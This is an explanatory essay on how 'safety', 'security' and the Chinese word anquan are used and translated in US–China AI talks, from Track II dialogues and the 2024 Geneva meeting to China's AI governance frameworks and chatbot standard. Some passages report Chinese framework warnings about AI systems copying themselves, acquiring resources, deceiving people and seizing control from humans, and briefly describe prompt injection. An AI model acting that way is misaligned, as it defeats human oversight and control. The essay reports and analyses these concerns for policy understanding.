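# The words "safety" and "security" in US–China dialogues on AI risk

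## The dialogues and the two English words

The United States and China held their first official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva in May 2024. By then, American and Chinese scholars had been meeting unofficially on related questions for about five years. English has two words for what the participants worry about, "safety" and "security". Chinese has one common word for both, *anquan* (安全), which also covers state security. A Chinese delegate who raises AI *anquan* may mean a software failure, a hacking attack, or a threat to the government, and the interpreter has to choose an English word.

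### Safety and security in English

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before AI. They use "safety" for protection from unintended harm and "security" for protection from deliberate harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), of Ohio State University, apply this distinction to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to people, their surroundings or institutions, even when its goals, training data or working conditions are uncertain. They define it as secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operation, so that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with the system and it keeps running.

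A chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, with no attacker involved, has a safety problem. A security problem arises when an attacker uses prompt injection, which is text that tricks a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions, to make it write malicious code. Lin and colleagues also class misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a safety problem. This places the gravest fears about AI under safety, including the fear that a very capable system could threaten human survival.

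Accidental and deliberate harm call for different defenses, which Lin and colleagues illustrate with a message sent over a noisy line. Alice runs her text through a public formula to get a short number called a checksum, and sends both to Bob. Bob runs the same formula on the text he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could change the text and replace the checksum with one that matches, and Bob would not notice. To prevent this, Alice has to compute the number with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. The same difference appears in regulation, where safety rules rely on testing a system before its release, while security rules rely on cybersecurity standards and plans for responding to a break-in.

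Many real cases involve both safety and security. If an attacker remotely takes over a self-driving car and it crashes, a security breach has caused a safety failure. A safety flaw can also create a security problem, as when a developer overlooks a bias in a model and a propagandist learns to exploit it. The remedies can conflict, since opening a model to inspection helps engineers find faults but also helps attackers find weak points. A bystander who sees only the wrecked car cannot tell whether a hacker or a software bug caused the crash.

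### Where English speakers disagree

Many English speakers do not follow the usage that Lin and colleagues propose. From the mid-2000s, "AI safety" mostly meant keeping hypothetical future machines, at least as capable as humans, beneficial to humanity. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned attention to accidents in existing kinds of machine learning and treated security as a neighboring field. Other researchers count resistance to attack as part of safety. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also includes malicious use under safety, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It defines "security" more narrowly, as a system's resilience to technical interference, including leaks of its code.

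Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write disinformation and it does. This is a safety risk in the terminology of Bengio's report. Lin and colleagues place deliberate misuse under security, although this case fits their definition awkwardly because the user has not attacked anything and the system has done what the user asked. Two Americans could agree on all the facts and still use different words for the case.

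For Lin and colleagues, security means protecting the AI system itself: the model, its data and the computers it runs on. Government officials who speak of security often mean national security, the protection of the state and its interests. Events in September 2026 showed how loosely the two words are used even within English. Before a summit in Washington, US negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two governments then announced a channel for AI incidents with neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. CBS News reported this under the headline *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

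### Official talks, Track II dialogues and readouts

Diplomats call talks official, or Track I, when government representatives take part on behalf of their states. At Geneva, American delegates from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce met officials from at least six Chinese government and Communist Party bodies, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Official talks can end in commitments, but they don't have to. On the day of the Geneva meeting, Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* that US officials expected an exchange of views and no joint statement.

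A Track II dialogue brings together scholars, scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments. One of the earlier ones on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS). It has run since 2019, according to *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* by Sun and Liu (2024), two of the center's researchers. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the teams met quietly in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The dialogue continued through a pandemic and a change of US president. The thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, drew more than 30 people, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

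Brookings describes this dialogue as one about AI in national security, and much of its agenda covers military issues such as autonomous weapons, human control of them, and the risk of unintended escalation. The US government announced the Geneva talks as being about AI "risk and safety". The American participants in the two tracks therefore started from different English words, and a conclusion about *anquan* that holds for one track may not hold for the other.

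How much Track II dialogue matters to governments is hard to establish. Tsinghua CISS devoted part of a 2026 podcast to whether such dialogue is "merely talking". The most plausible example of its influence concerns nuclear weapons. Before the Geneva talks, Brookings reported a common understanding between its team and Tsinghua's that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use them. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed the need for human control over that decision, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Track II understanding may have contributed, but the specialist newsletter aisafetychina credits the official Geneva talks in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Both accounts could be right, and nobody has published the internal papers that would show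 how either president's staff arrived at the wording.

That last source from the White House is a readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side has usually not agreed to. After the closed-door talks in Geneva, the two governments issued separate summaries, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, and each put its own complaints on record. Officials choose what goes into a readout, so a topic it omits may still have been raised. Differences in emphasis are still somewhat informative. After the presidents' meeting in November 2023, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) described a shared need to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese statement was vaguer on AI, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023).

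The Chinese government also publishes English versions of its readouts, such as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). When one of these versions uses "safety" or "security", the government chose that word itself, so the text is better evidence of what it wants English readers to understand than a translation by a newspaper or think tank.

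### The meetings from 2019 to 2026

- **2019.** Brookings and Tsinghua CISS begin their Track II dialogue.
- **15 November 2023.** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting at Woodside near San Francisco, agree to government talks on AI.
- **14 May 2024.** Officials of the two governments hold those talks in Geneva.
- **16 November 2024.** Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
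- **May 2026.** President Donald Trump visits China from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese spokesperson announces that Trump and Xi have agreed to a new government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **20 September 2026.** Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead trade talks in New York that also take in AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
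- **23–25 September 2026.** During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agree to establish the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
- **19 November 2026.** Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen, as reported by Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent says afterwards that they agreed humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

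Chinese writers usually call the Woodside meeting the San Francisco summit. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official track back to that meeting.

According to aisafetychina, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks in the two years between Geneva and the May 2026 agreement, although the presidents touched on them in Lima. When talks resumed, a different part of each government handled them. In Geneva, a White House technology adviser and a State Department envoy had led the American side, and the Chinese side had included the foreign ministry. In New York, the principals were the Treasury secretary, the US trade representative and a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the New York exchange the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation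 mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). People who negotiate tariffs and export controls may well understand AI risk differently from people who work on technology policy, whether they speak English or Chinese.

In late September 2026, Trump ordered the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but in American documents from this period SI means AI of any kind. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House had already announced that both countries agreed to the new term, and it named the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". In its English report on the same agreement,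 Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

### Why participants worry about words

People in both tracks have treated vocabulary as a problem worth discussing officially. US officials told Han that the Geneva talks would cover how the two countries define "risk" and "safety". A few months earlier, Sun and Liu had recommended that the governments begin with AI terminology, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had started compiling glossaries. According to aisafetychina, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, was still asking for dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks in May 2026.

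Xiao also warned that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. A channel for reporting incidents could help, provided each side knows what the other would report through it. Both Stan and Berkowitz noted that the White House did not explain in September what would count as an incident.

It is also unclear whether the two governments entered the new dialogue with the same dangers in mind. In May, Bessent described its purpose as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". Bessent was talking about people with bad intentions, which Lin and colleagues would call a security matter, while Xie's metaphor suggests preventing accidents. The two officials may have wanted different talks, or each may have mentioned one part of a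 subject they shared. Two short remarks are not enough to tell which, or whether the two sides mean the same risks when they talk about AI *anquan*.

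## The Chinese word anquan and how it is translated

In technical and legal writing, *anquan* (安全) seldom stands alone. Chinese writers put another word in front of it, and most of the resulting compounds have a settled English translation. *Guojia* means "state", so *guojia anquan* is national security. *Shuju* means "data", so *shuju anquan* is data security. Seven compounds come up often in discussions of AI:

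| Compound | First part means | Usual English | Example of its subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *gongneng anquan* (功能安全) | function | functional safety | A fault in a car's electronics that could injure someone |
| *yuqi gongneng anquan* (预期功能安全) | intended function | safety of the intended functionality | A sensor with no fault that still misses a pedestrian in fog |
| *wangluo anquan* (网络安全) | network | cybersecurity | A break-in at a power company's computers |
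| *xinxi anquan* (信息安全) | information | information security | Keeping files secret, unaltered and available |
| *shuju anquan* (数据安全) | data | data security | A leak of customers' records |
| *guojia anquan* (国家安全) | state | national security | Threats to the state, including its political system |
| *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) | artificial intelligence | AI safety or AI security | Depends on the writer |

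English speakers say "safety" for the first two and "security" for the next four, while the Chinese word stays the same.

Chinese readers can usually tell whether *anquan* means safety or security. National standards define some compounds, so an engineer who sees *gongneng anquan* ("functional safety") on a document about car electronics knows that it concerns faults and injuries. Laws such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law define others. Writers can also drop the modifier when the subject is clear. In a manual for train brakes, *anquan* alone means preventing injuries, and in advice about passwords it means keeping intruders out.

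### When the modifier and the context fail

Zhao (2026) argues in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") that context helps less when a text has to mention both safety and security. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference between the two, and that context can often make up for the shared word within a single field. But English-speaking engineers have a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe", meaning that a hacker who can reach a machine may be able to make it hurt someone. Translated word for word into Chinese, this becomes "if it is not *anquan*, it is not *anquan*". The research field of "safety-security co-assurance" likewise becomes "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance".

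Zhao opens with a British example. The UK government created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and crime. In a literal Chinese translation, the old and new names would be identical, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

Chinese also lacks a term that covers safety in general but excludes security. *Gongneng anquan* covers only harm from malfunctions, and *xitong anquan* (系统安全) can mean either system safety or system security.

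*Anquan* can be misread even when it has a familiar modifier. *Xinxi anquan* normally means "information security", but Zhao points to three national vehicle standards that have *xinxi anquan* in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, "information security" refers mainly to how information spreads and what it contains. The same compound may therefore concern the secrecy of files, the hacking of cars or the control of online content.

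In Zhao's most detailed hypothetical case, a company argues that its self-driving car is *anquan* because it has a countermeasure for every dangerous situation its engineers identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road, so a security breach defeats the safety claim. If the review documents call both problems *anquan*, the reviewers may check only whether the list of dangerous situations is complete and never ask how the company protects its updates. Zhao uses the case to argue for a separate word for security, *anbao*, but does not cite a real review that went wrong in this way. The mistake is plausible, but nobody has measured how common it is.

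The compound for AI, *rengong zhineng anquan*, is the hardest to define. In the broad sense used in a CAICT paper translated by DigiChina, it covers attacks on AI, harm from AI, and protection by means of AI. The paper divides AI *anquan* into many branches. Some are technical, such as weaknesses in networks, data and algorithms, and others are social, including structural unemployment. The national branch covers military security and the security of the political system, which AI could affect through its use in shaping public opinion. The paper also includes the use of AI to protect security, such as through censorship and the monitoring of public opinion.

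CAICT's researchers still use modifiers to distinguish fields of *anquan*. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on governing AI *anquan*, contrasts AI *anquan* with the older fields of network *anquan* and data *anquan*. It finds that the risks of AI take more varied forms and that defenses against them are less developed. A Chinese reader can follow this easily because the modifiers name the three fields. But the modifiers don't show whether the harm is accidental or deliberate, which an English translator needs to know.

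### The AI Safety Governance Framework in two languages

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts national standards, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024. The framework is non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users of AI. The committee supplied the English text itself.

The Chinese title is *Rengong zhineng anquan zhili kuangjia* (人工智能安全治理框架), and TC260 translated *anquan* there as "safety". The Framework's first principle, however, is a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", with equal emphasis on development and security. This wording comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which the Framework was written to implement. The initiative's Chinese text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, uses the same four adjectives before *anquan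 guan* (安全观), a "view of *anquan*", and also calls for equal weight on development and *anquan*. "Security" in the principle therefore almost certainly translates the same word as "safety" in the title.

The committee's translators probably wrote "security" in the principle because the four adjectives belong to an established phrase in Chinese diplomacy. In *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, an article on China's approach to governing AI *anquan*, Liu and Xu (2025) explain the governance of AI under four headings (common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable *anquan*) and present it as a way of carrying out Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative. In Chinese, this link needs no justification because both subjects are already called *anquan*. An English reader who starts from "AI safety" would see a foreign policy doctrine about relations between states as a change of topic.

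TC260 also uses the two words inconsistently elsewhere in the text. It describes the collection of personal data without consent as a security risk, although no attacker need be involved, but puts adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately feeds a model misleading input, under "inherent safety risks". It puts harmful or false content under "information and content safety", and in explaining that item it mentions the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security" in one sentence. TC260 heads one passage "Safety and security risks" and pairs the two words again in a later chapter on governance, but does not explain in either place how they differ.

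The item on supply chains matters most for talks with the United States. TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt supplies of chips, software and tools, and it also lists this among the inherent safety risks of AI. US officials defend their controls on chip exports on national security grounds and are unlikely to expect them in a list of AI safety risks. A Chinese official who brought up chip exports in talks on AI *anquan* could be following TC260's list, while the Americans might think the official had changed the subject.

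Other English writers gave the Framework different titles. *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (Xinhua, 2024), the state news agency's report on the release, uses both "security" and "safety" in one sentence about the governing principles. China Daily's story was headlined *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024). *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a law firm's note for English-speaking clients, also translates the title with "security". A reader of only the English headlines could easily think that China had issued two frameworks.

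### How an American translator chose "security"

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had translated the same committee's work earlier. In October 2019 a working group of TC260 completed a white paper on standards for AI *anquan*, and CSET published its translation the following May as *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019). In a note, the translator explains that "security" fits *anquan* better than "safety" in most of the paper, and that debatable cases "default" to "security".

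This choice makes sense because the working group regarded AI *anquan* as part of cybersecurity and based its definition on the one in China's Cybersecurity Law. Much of the paper is also about attacks, such as data poisoning and model theft. A fixed default also lets readers see that the Chinese authors kept using one word, which would be hidden if the translator had alternated between "safety" and "security".

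But the definition is wider than the English title suggests. TC260 defines AI security as measures to prevent attacks, intrusions and illegal use, as well as accidents, so that a system keeps running stably and reliably. The system must also be transparent and fair. The paper explains robustness partly as minimizing unintentional injuries, which is close to what Lin and colleagues call safety. Elsewhere it raises concerns about medical misdiagnosis, self-driving car crashes and job losses. Readers interested in accidents might overlook the paper because it is called "AI Security", although it discusses them at some length.

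CSET's translator did use "safety" for physical harm to people, in phrases such as "personal safety". Other translators used the word more broadly. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of an earlier Chinese white paper on AI standardization has a section headed "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues". The China Electronics Standardization Institute oversaw the earlier paper and helped write the 2019 one.

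American translators called TC260's subject "AI security" in 2020, and the committee itself called it "AI safety" in 2024. The Chinese word was the same both times, so the different English terms do not show a change of policy. TC260 has not explained its choice, but it may have used "AI safety" to attract foreign readers, since Britain had held an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

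### Political and content security

Two other compounds have no close equivalent in English discussions of AI. Political security (*zhengzhi anquan*, 政治安全) means protecting the Communist Party's rule and the political system. Content security (*neirong anquan*, 内容安全) means controlling what information reaches the public. A national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services applies both concepts.

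The standard sets basic *anquan* requirements. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, dates the standard's release to March 2025. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, dates the final version to 25 April. The standard took effect that November. It is formally a recommendation, but Concordia reports that companies have to submit test materials based on it when they register a service, so in practice they must comply.

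Translators have disagreed about this text too. CSET's 2024 translation of an earlier version has "Basic Safety Requirements" in its title. Concordia refers to 31 "security risks", while China Media Project translates the heading for the same risks as "Main Safety and Security Risks".

Companies must test their systems for these risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they must update at least monthly. The questions must cover every type of output and every language the service offers. Concordia groups the risks into five categories: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's legitimate rights and interests, and risks specific to particular fields.

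An English-speaking safety researcher would readily recognize discrimination as a safety problem, and would probably accept invasions of privacy and wrong answers in a field such as medicine. Commercial misconduct would seem more like a legal matter. The standard's first category would be only partly familiar. It includes promoting terrorism and extremism, which American developers also test for, but also "undermining national unity and social stability".

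A set of sample questions suggests what this last phrase covers. China Media Project reports that a body involved in drafting the standard helped write them and that they were on sale as a supplement the year before the standard's release. In these questions, advocacy of human rights can threaten state power, and Taiwan's democratization counts as undermining national unity. The questions are not part of the standard, so a regulator may not apply every one, but they are the most concrete public evidence of how people close to the drafting understood political security.

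China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for exchange programs that help preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programs and described the government's efforts to protect the cultures of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programs, including government-sponsored ones. A few prompts can't show how the chatbots generally behave, but these answers illustrate the gap in meaning, because an answer that an American tester would mark as evasive may be what a Chinese content-security test requires.

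The standard omits the risks that many English-speaking safety researchers fear most. An early preparatory document mentioned AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves, and systems that could help create malware or biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed this passage before publishing the first draft of the national standard, and according to AI Safety in China they have not restored it. Concordia explains that the standard covers models already in use, while these dangers lie mostly in the future. China Media Project sees political control as the government's first priority. The two explanations are compatible, but the difference in emphasis also underlies a dispute over the value of Chinese companies' pledges on AI *anquan*.

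One of two companion standards on training data distinguishes "functional" annotations, which make a model more capable, from annotations for *anquan*, which teach it to avoid the 31 risks. Developers must use at least 200 examples for each risk when they fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose. Concordia calls these examples "security annotations". An American developer would call similar work safety training, so the translation can make two companies' practices look less alike than they are.

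### Loss of control in the second version of the Framework

TC260's Framework gives a different picture of Chinese concerns from the chatbot standard because it includes the risk that people lose control of AI. TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find growing concern over this risk in the new version, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

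TC260 had already warned in the 2024 version that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. This warning was the last item in the list of risks, in a group headed "Ethical risks" that began with discrimination.

In version 2.0 the committee gave the idea a higher rank. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, discussed the change in a commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that guided the drafting. According to China Daily, Wang pointed to a new governing principle about trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and called the shift a "major leap". The commentary is not a statement of government policy, but its publication on the regulator's website suggests that officials did not object to it.

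The drafters also added practical measures, including kill switches and ways to return a system to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes a new scale of five risk levels and a new category for the wider effects of AI on jobs, energy and education. The revised Framework is still a technical document that companies have no direct legal duty to follow. The chatbot standard has more force, but its drafters left out loss of control.

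English speakers who use "AI safety" in its older sense would recognize this part of the Framework, and here the two countries' vocabularies overlap. Yet in the same commentary Wang wrote that the Framework should protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An English writer would probably call the first a security matter and the last a safety matter, and might not connect social stability with either. In Chinese, all three fit under *anquan*. A Chinese delegate may therefore sincerely want to discuss loss of control, whose scope the two sides define differently, and still see it as part of the same subject as public order.

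### An interpreter's choices

A translator can explain a choice in a note, as CSET's translator did, but an interpreter at a meeting has only seconds to decide. Published guidance for interpreters on *anquan* is hard to find. The closest evidence, from Golden (2024) in *Chinese-English Communication Risks*, concerns other words.

At a meeting in a Spanish think tank, Golden heard an official Chinese interpreter hesitate over whether to translate *wenming* (文明) into Spanish as "civilization" or "civics". At another closed meeting, European experts used the English word "meritocracy", and their Chinese counterparts began to argue among themselves over which of several Chinese words it meant. Golden concluded that both sides needed to stop and agree on a definition. The participants in the second meeting noticed the problem themselves because they all knew Chinese. In the first meeting, it was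 noticed only because the interpreter hesitated, and a more fluent interpreter might have picked a word without anyone realizing there was a choice.

Suppose that an American delegate says: "We want to discuss AI safety, not national security." (The sentence is invented.) The second half is easy to interpret, because *guojia anquan* is the fixed term for national security. For "AI safety", the interpreter has at least five choices:

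| Choice | Chinese version | Back into English |
|---|---|---|
| *Anquan* alone | 我们想讨论安全，而不是国家安全。 | We want to discuss security, not national security. |
| A compound | 我们想讨论人工智能安全，而不是国家安全。 | We want to discuss AI security, not national security. |
| A doublet (two words for one) | 我们想讨论人工智能的安全性和可靠性，而不是国家安全。 | We want to discuss the safety and reliability of AI, not national security. |
| An explanatory phrase | 我们想讨论如何防止人工智能系统自身出错或失控，而不是国家安全。 | We want to discuss how to prevent AI systems from making errors or getting out of control, not national security. |
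| The English term kept | 我们想讨论 AI safety，而不是国家安全。 | We want to discuss AI safety, not national security. |

If the translation uses only *anquan*, the Chinese listener hears that the Americans want to discuss every part of a broad subject except one. They could mean cybersecurity, crime or the safety of machines. The listener can narrow it down if the delegates have been talking about AI all morning, but an opening statement has no earlier discussion to provide that context.

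The compound is the standard translation, and most interpreters would probably choose it. It restores the reference to AI but does not specify the kind of harm. An official who regulates chatbots may think of the 31 risks, while one who has worked with TC260 may think of chip supply. The sentence can also be translated back into English with "security" in place of "safety", a word the American did not use. A narrower compound, *gongneng anquan*, would exclude hackers and propaganda, but it would also exclude a system that runs without any fault and pursues an aim nobody intended, which may be what she most wants to discuss.

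A doublet narrows the meaning by adding a related word. Chinese officials already have a model for this in the Foreign Ministry's text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which lists *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness together as qualities of AI technology. "Safety and reliability" suggests accidents, but it describes misuse poorly, and some English speakers include misuse in AI safety.

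Interpreters working from Chinese into English can use a different doublet, "safety and security", when they can't tell what a speaker means by *anquan*. This avoids a wrong guess, but it can suggest that the speaker deliberately raised two topics. If an interpreter used it to translate the compound version back into English, the American would seem to have proposed talks on "AI safety and security".

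The explanatory phrase is the clearest of the five, but it requires the interpreter to decide what the delegate meant. The version above covers errors and loss of control. If she also had terrorists in mind, the interpreter has dropped part of her proposal, and the Chinese side may answer a narrower offer than the one she made. Many interpreters would hesitate to define a government's position for it. The risk is smaller if the delegation agrees on the phrase with its interpreter beforehand.

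Keeping the English term avoids a wrong translation. Zhao similarly recommends that academic authors put the English word in brackets when they first mention safety or security. A Chinese scientist who reads papers in English would understand "AI safety", but an official from another field might not. Even fluent listeners could understand it differently, since English speakers disagree about whether it includes misuse. The Chinese delegation will also have to translate the term when it writes its readout, most likely as *rengong zhineng anquan*.

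None of the five choices fully preserves the contrast in the American's sentence. According to AI Safety in China, China's first white paper on national security, from May 2025, includes AI among more than 20 fields of what officials call "big security" (*da anquan*, 大安全). To an official who thinks in these terms, AI *anquan* is one part of national security, so an offer to discuss the first but not the second makes little sense. The official might also take it as a polite refusal to talk about chip exports, because Washington justifies its export controls on national security grounds. The delegate could avoid much of this by leaving out both labels and naming the events that worry her, such as a model copying itself to another company's servers. An interpreter can translate that without choosing between safety and security.

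## The Geneva talks of May 2024

American officials went to Geneva aware that the two governments might not mean the same thing by "safety". On 10 May 2024, four days before the meeting, one official told reporters on condition of anonymity, "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here," according to Dou (2024) of The Washington Post. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) also noted that the two powers had yet to agree on what using AI safely meant.

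### What the two governments announced

The White House announced talks on "artificial intelligence (AI) risk and safety". The two governments would explain how they understood and were addressing the risks of advanced AI systems. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* quotes an official at the briefing describing the plan as "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI". The Americans ruled out joint research and refused to negotiate over "our technology protection policies", a phrase that covers the export controls on advanced chips.

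The briefers themselves used "security" as well as "safety". Han reported that one wanted the world to adopt the American approach to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Another told reporters that the United States had long dealt with competitors on "global safety and security". An official also complained that China was deploying AI in its military and security services in ways that undermined American and allied national security.

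The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement of 13 May had no equivalent of "safety", so the meeting had two names before the talks began in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the two sides would discuss "technological risks of AI, global governance and other issues of respective concern".

The difference is unlikely to have been an oversight. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes months of preparation before the presidents agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to hold talks, and Han reported several more conversations about the agenda after that. "AI risk and safety" is also easy to translate into Chinese, for instance as *rengong zhineng fengxian he anquan* (人工智能风险和安全). The ministry probably preferred its own description. Correspondence about the agenda could confirm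 this, but neither government has released it.

The last item in the Chinese announcement, "other issues of respective concern", is vague enough to include chip exports, and the ministry presented the whole list as something both sides had agreed to. At the American briefing, an official similarly called the talks a chance to communicate "respective areas of concern". The negotiators may well have settled on a catch-all item that let each delegation raise whatever it liked. If so, Chinese officials who brought up export controls were following the agenda as they understood it, although the Americans had told reporters that the talks were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety".

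The Institute for China-America Studies, a think tank in Washington, predicted in April that the American delegation would concentrate on managing the development of the most advanced models, while Beijing would prefer to talk about developing AI together. American officials had already ruled out discussing joint development. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Han that China had reasons to attend anyway, because it could gain insight and influence through international discussions and present itself as a responsible power.

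### The delegations

Between them, the two governments' readouts list nine bodies that sent officials. They name only three people, the chairs.

| Side | Body | Its work | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Council (White House) | Coordinates security and foreign policy for the president | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security |
| United States | Department of State | Diplomacy | Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology |
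| United States | Department of Commerce | Trade and industry, including export controls | |
| China | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy | Yang Tao, head of the department for North America and Oceania |
| China | Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy | |
| China | National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulation of the internet and of AI services | |
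| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial and telecommunications policy | |
| China | Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | The Communist Party's coordination of foreign policy | |

The meeting lasted seven hours, according to Bloomberg's *Seven hours in Geneva hotel highlights US-China struggle on AI*. The version of the story in The Japan Times puts each delegation at roughly nine officials. The Chinese officials came from six bodies, so most of those bodies can have had only one or two representatives.

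The choice of chairs drew immediate comment. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry had given the talks to the department that manages relations with the United States, although its arms control department normally handled negotiations on the global governance of AI. The newsletter inferred that Beijing regarded the meeting chiefly as US–China diplomacy and secondarily as a discussion of AI safety, while Washington regarded it as a professional exchange about AI.

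The inference about China is reasonable, because the ministry had two suitable departments and chose one of them. The inference about the United States is weaker, because Chhabra's post combined technology with national security and Center was a State Department envoy. A Chinese official could have concluded from their posts that Washington regarded the meeting as security policy.

No public account describes the interpreting at Geneva, so it is not known who interpreted or which Chinese expression they used when an American said "AI safety". Chhabra, Center and Yang do not appear to have published recollections of the discussion. Any claim that an interpreter's choice of word affected the meeting is therefore conjecture.

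### The two readouts

The White House published its readout under the name of Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson. Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on its WeChat blog. Geopolitechs (2024) reproduced the Chinese text with an English translation, but the translations below are more literal.

| Part of the readout | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | "artificial intelligence (AI) risk and safety" | 人工智能科技风险、全球治理 ("AI technology risks, global governance") and other issues of concern to each side |
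| What the sides exchanged | Perspectives on "AI safety and risk management" | 技术风险的看法和治理举措 ("views on technical risks and governance measures"), and steps to use AI for economic and social development |
| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | 有益、安全、公平 ("beneficial, *anquan*, fair") |
| International rules | Continued work on a "global consensus" | 联合国主渠道作用 ("the United Nations' role as main channel") |
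| The complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China) | 对华限制打压 ("restriction and suppression of China") |
| The next step | "open lines of communication on AI risk and safety" | Carrying out the 重要共识 ("important consensus") that the presidents reached in San Francisco |

Both readouts refer to risk. The American one uses "risk" or "risks" four times, and the Chinese one uses *fengxian* (风险), the ordinary word for risk, three times. One of the Chinese phrases, *jishu fengxian* (技术风险), matches the "technical risks" that an American official had mentioned to reporters. The Chinese readout also records that both sides recognized opportunities and risks in the development of AI.

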